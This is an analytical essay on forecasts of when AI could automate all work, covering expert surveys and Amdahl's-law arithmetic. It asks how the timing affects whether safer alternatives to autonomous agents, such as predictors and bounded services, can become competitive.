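Full automation means that machines are able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Employers may then take many more years to hand the work over. Forecasts of when machines will have that ability also vary greatly depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked some of the 2,778 AI researchers who responded when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when the same would be true of every occupation. It told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047, but not every occupation until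 2116.

AI Impacts published a new edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2042 for all tasks and by 2098 for all occupations. In the 2016 survey, the date for tasks was 2061.

The 56-year gap is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain it, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. The order of the questions may also matter, because respondents in the occupations group first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about specific jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind.

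These dates also depend on how an analyst combines the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. So 2042 is a result of this analysis rather than a year that half the researchers named.

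The direction of any bias in the sample is also unclear. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The leading AI companies publish less at those venues than they used to, so the survey probably includes too few of their researchers, who tend to expect faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. The answers also predate most of the agents that companies were selling in 2026.

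Automation could come long after AI becomes capable of it. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study that asked 69 economists, along with AI specialists and forecasters, about a "rapid progress" scenario in which, by 2030, AI can do years of research in days and act with as much agency as a chief executive. The economists still expected 59.3% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2030, compared with about 61.9% at the time of the study.

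The argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on the work being automated first. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* predicts that superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading through the economy. A developer could then be running superhuman planners while most other firms were still working out how to use chatbots. How far automation has spread matters more for whether people can reverse course, since a company that still employs its clerks can more easily switch off its agents.

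### Forecasts of 2027 and of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

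- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

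The 2050 date assumes that the system arrives at all, so the experts' overall 50% date is later, around 2057. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% of the cases in which the system arrives (0.5 / 0.8), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The result is approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

A system could also meet this definition well before full automation. It might do no physical work, leave a tenth of the tasks to people, and cost five times as much as an accountant. Few firms would replace their accountants with it unless they badly needed the speed.

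The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely only on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. It could pass this milestone and still have good reasons to keep its researchers, because people and AI together might get better results than AI alone. The case for tools depends on whether people add enough to justify their cost and the delay they cause, and they could still do so after the milestone.

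The group's forecasts have changed quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

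METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest reason for the change in November. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI was already making progress 1.7 times faster. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. Their simpler extrapolations now put a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while a version of their full model adjusted to match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

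Such a large surprise could mean that the model was too slow, or that METR's estimate is too high. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests. According to Naam, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time in real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the group's earlier *AI 2027* scenario implies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

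Recent experience gives some reason to think that 2050 is too late a date for full automation. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey fits this pattern. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success, but METR had measured 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed. However, a good forecasting record over 18 months doesn't tell us much about how long the hardest remaining parts of people's jobs will take to automate.

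### The last hundredth of the work

The date matters partly because the incentive to remove people changes as automation nears completion. Suppose a job takes people 1,000 hours, with each step following the one before, and machines do any step they take over 100 times faster. Amdahl's law then gives these figures:

| Share of the work automated | Hours of human work | Hours of machine work | Overall speed-up | Extra speed from automating another 1% of the original work |
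|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 2 | 2% |
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 50 | 99% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 100 | |

The pressure to remove people from a job is strongest when they do the least work. If a job takes people 1,000 hours and AI works 100 times faster, automating the first 10 hours of human work makes the job about 1% faster. Automating the last 10 hours cuts the job from 19.9 hours to 10, so a firm that does these jobs one after another can finish about twice as many in a year.

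This pressure comes entirely from saving time, because each hour automated saves the same wages at every stage. If the staff earn $50 an hour, automating 10 hours saves $500 whether those hours are the first or the last. A firm that isn't in a hurry has no more reason to automate the last 10 hours than the first, and it may have less, because the last human step is likely to be the final check, where a mistake costs most. The doubling also assumes that a machine can do that step as well as the person did.

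Better tools can capture part of the benefit of full automation. If a clearer display cut the last 10 hours of human work to five, with machines doing the rest, the job would take about 15 hours, and the speed-up would rise from 50 to 67. An agent that did everything would then be 1.5 times as fast, instead of twice as fast.

In many businesses, the last 10 hours of human work on each job don't limit production. An employee who works 2,000 hours a year could once finish two 1,000-hour jobs. When each job needs only 10 hours from her, she can finish 200, a hundredfold increase, provided that the machines work on other jobs while she is busy. Her part makes each customer wait about 20 hours instead of 10, but removing her would increase output only if the firm had customers for more than 200 jobs per employee and couldn't hire anyone else.

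Physical delays also reduce the benefit of removing people from the work. Suppose 100 of the original 1,000 hours are spent waiting for a laboratory test that no machine can speed up. If people do 10 hours of the remaining work and machines do the rest, the whole job takes 118.9 hours. Removing the people cuts this to 109 hours, only 9% faster. Inc. Russia reports that people in science also have to check and interpret a growing number of AI results. Firms will want to automate that kind of work next.

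Some customers will also pay for a human teacher, nurse or waiter even if a machine could do the job more cheaply. Their preference keeps people employed, but not necessarily in control. A hotel could have human staff at every desk while an AI agent set its prices and planned its expansion.

How soon firms will reach the bottom rows of the table depends on the type of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on text-based tasks from American jobs. On tasks that take people about 1.5 hours, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, by 2030 they will complete most text-based tasks to a just-acceptable standard with success rates of 88–97%.

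Raising the success rate from 88% to 97% would roughly triple the speed-up, from about 8 times to 25 times, if people redid every failed task and machines did the others 100 times faster. But checking every task to find the failures would use up much of the time saved. Mertens and colleagues also found that AI's abilities improve gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few of them. That would give firms and governments some warning before the pressure peaked.

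### If full automation comes early

If full automation arrives within a few years, the systems developers are already building will probably do most of the work. In late 2026, these were general models trained to act. Bounded services could be ready in time, since companies can build them on the same models. But LawZero needs a predictor trained from the start on specially prepared data, and it doesn't expect to demonstrate its first working products until 2027. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives that year, LawZero will have had almost no time to raise money for full-scale training, let alone find customers.

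The expectation of early automation could favour agents even if it is wrong. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked people how much of their own job AI would be capable of doing by 2030. More than half of Anthropic's staff said 80% or more, compared with only 5% of American workers. Someone who expects progress this fast has little reason to start work on a safer design that needs eight years of research. If many people at AI companies think this way, the alternatives may still be undeveloped in eight years, even though there was enough time to develop them. Anyone who accepts RAND's estimate that bringing takeoff forward by a year is worth more than half of GDP will be even less willing to wait.

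If full automation came early, ordinary firms would have little time to reorganize around agents. Most of them might still be using chatbots when developers built the first planners that could outperform the best executives. In that case, a few AI companies would have chosen agents over the alternatives, more to speed up their own research than to meet demand from insurers or shops.

A few companies are easier to restrain than a whole economy, and their customers would not yet depend on the new systems. Lifland and colleagues recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, though their forecasts assume this doesn't happen. If it did, full automation could come late instead of early, and the alternatives would have the time they need to compete.

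### If full automation comes late

If full automation is decades away, the alternatives have a much better chance of competing with agents. Researchers could test whether a system that only predicts can be as capable as an agent, and find better ways to direct people to the cases where AI is wrong. Courts could settle who pays when an agent does harm, and insurers would have past claims to base their prices on.

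People would also remain useful for longer. As long as machines can't do some steps of a job, a person has to do them and can often check the other steps at little extra cost. A building inspector who has to visit the site anyway can look over the AI's calculations while she is there. Once a machine can make the visit, the firm has to pay for all her time just to have the calculations checked.

A later date for full automation would help the companies selling agents as well as those developing alternatives. The sellers would collect records of what their agents did and how it turned out, which would help them train better ones. Customers would reorganise their work around agents, and banks and websites would build ways for agents to pay and identify themselves. Suppose a safer system would then save a company $500,000 a year, but replacing its agents would cost $5 million. The change would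 take ten years to pay for itself, and few managers would approve it. If the safer system had arrived before the company reorganised, it would only have had to be slightly better than the agents.

Alternatives could benefit from some of the systems and records the agents left behind. A group of bounded services can use the same payment systems. Records of actions and their results would also help a predictor learn what actions lead to, and LawZero's rules allow this as long as developers don't reward the predictor for the effects of its own answers. But companies selling agents would own most of the records and might not share them with a competitor.

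A long delay probably helps the alternatives more in strategic work than in routine work. Firms are already giving routine tasks to agents, and that becomes harder to reverse each year. Few boards have given up control of strategy, so an alternative that became competitive in fifteen years might have few agents to displace there. This is encouraging because the strong claim is about strategic work.

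### Automated research on the alternatives

AI that automates research could help the alternatives catch up, but only if developers use it to work on them. Suppose that, at the present pace, agents need two more years to become superhuman strategic planners and predictors need six. If automated research makes progress on both three times faster, agents take eight months and predictors take two years. Agents still come first, but the gap shrinks from four years to sixteen months. If developers use automated research only for agents, the gap grows to five years and four months. Research on predictors would have to speed up three times as much as research on agents for both to be ready at the same time.

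The companies most likely to have automated researchers are those that sell agents. They have some reason to work on safer designs, especially after the incidents of 2026, but they also expect to lose to rivals if they fall behind. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025. Their most common concerns were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view. In that case, an outside group such as LawZero would be competing with companies whose best research systems it couldn't use.

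Automation may also help agents more than their alternatives because agents' progress is easier to measure. An automated researcher can test thousands of changes to a coding agent and keep those that complete more tasks. It's much harder to check that a predictor has no hidden goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names two obstacles to faster AI research in general: researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and they often wait a long time to learn whether an improvement worked. Both seem worse for a design that nobody has yet trained at scale.

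Forecasters are unsure whether automation will speed up research that much. The *Report* cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters a median 8% chance, that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had between 2018 and 2024. A modest speed-up would leave people more time to direct research towards the alternatives, but it would also do less to accelerate that research.

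### The possible orders

Full automation can't come before useful agents, because machines that do every job without help would have to include systems that act without approval. Competitive alternatives to agents could come before both, between them, or after both.

| Order of arrival | Weak claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives, agents, full automation | False | False if the alternatives stay competitive as the work becomes more strategic |
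| Agents, alternatives, full automation | True | Depends on whether the alternatives can do strategic work before APS systems are worth deploying |
| Agents, full automation, alternatives | True | Very probably true |

Whether agents or their alternatives come first can differ between kinds of work. Agents have already come first in software, and alternatives could still come first in much of medicine, but neither outcome determines who will plan a company's strategy.

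If alternatives arrive after useful agents but before full automation, the length of that period matters. They would have perhaps a year or two to become good enough for strategic work on the AI Futures Project's dates, and more than twenty years on the Forecasting Research Institute's. The strong claim is therefore much more likely to be true if the AI Futures Project is right about the timing, even though its forecasts are not directly about whether agents are better than predictors.

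Full automation means, by definition, that machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply without a person. A tool that needs a person then can't compete, except where customers want a person or the law requires one. Otherwise, only alternatives that work without people could still compete, such as a set of services or a predictor connected to readable code. To run a company, either would have to choose plans and carry them out, so it would probably be an APS system itself. Carlsmith raises the main exception, which is that machines might be able to do even this work without planning in his sense.

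An alternative that arrived after full automation could still matter if it was safer than the systems already in use. But its developers would then have to persuade companies to replace systems that were running well without any staff, or persuade a government to require the change.
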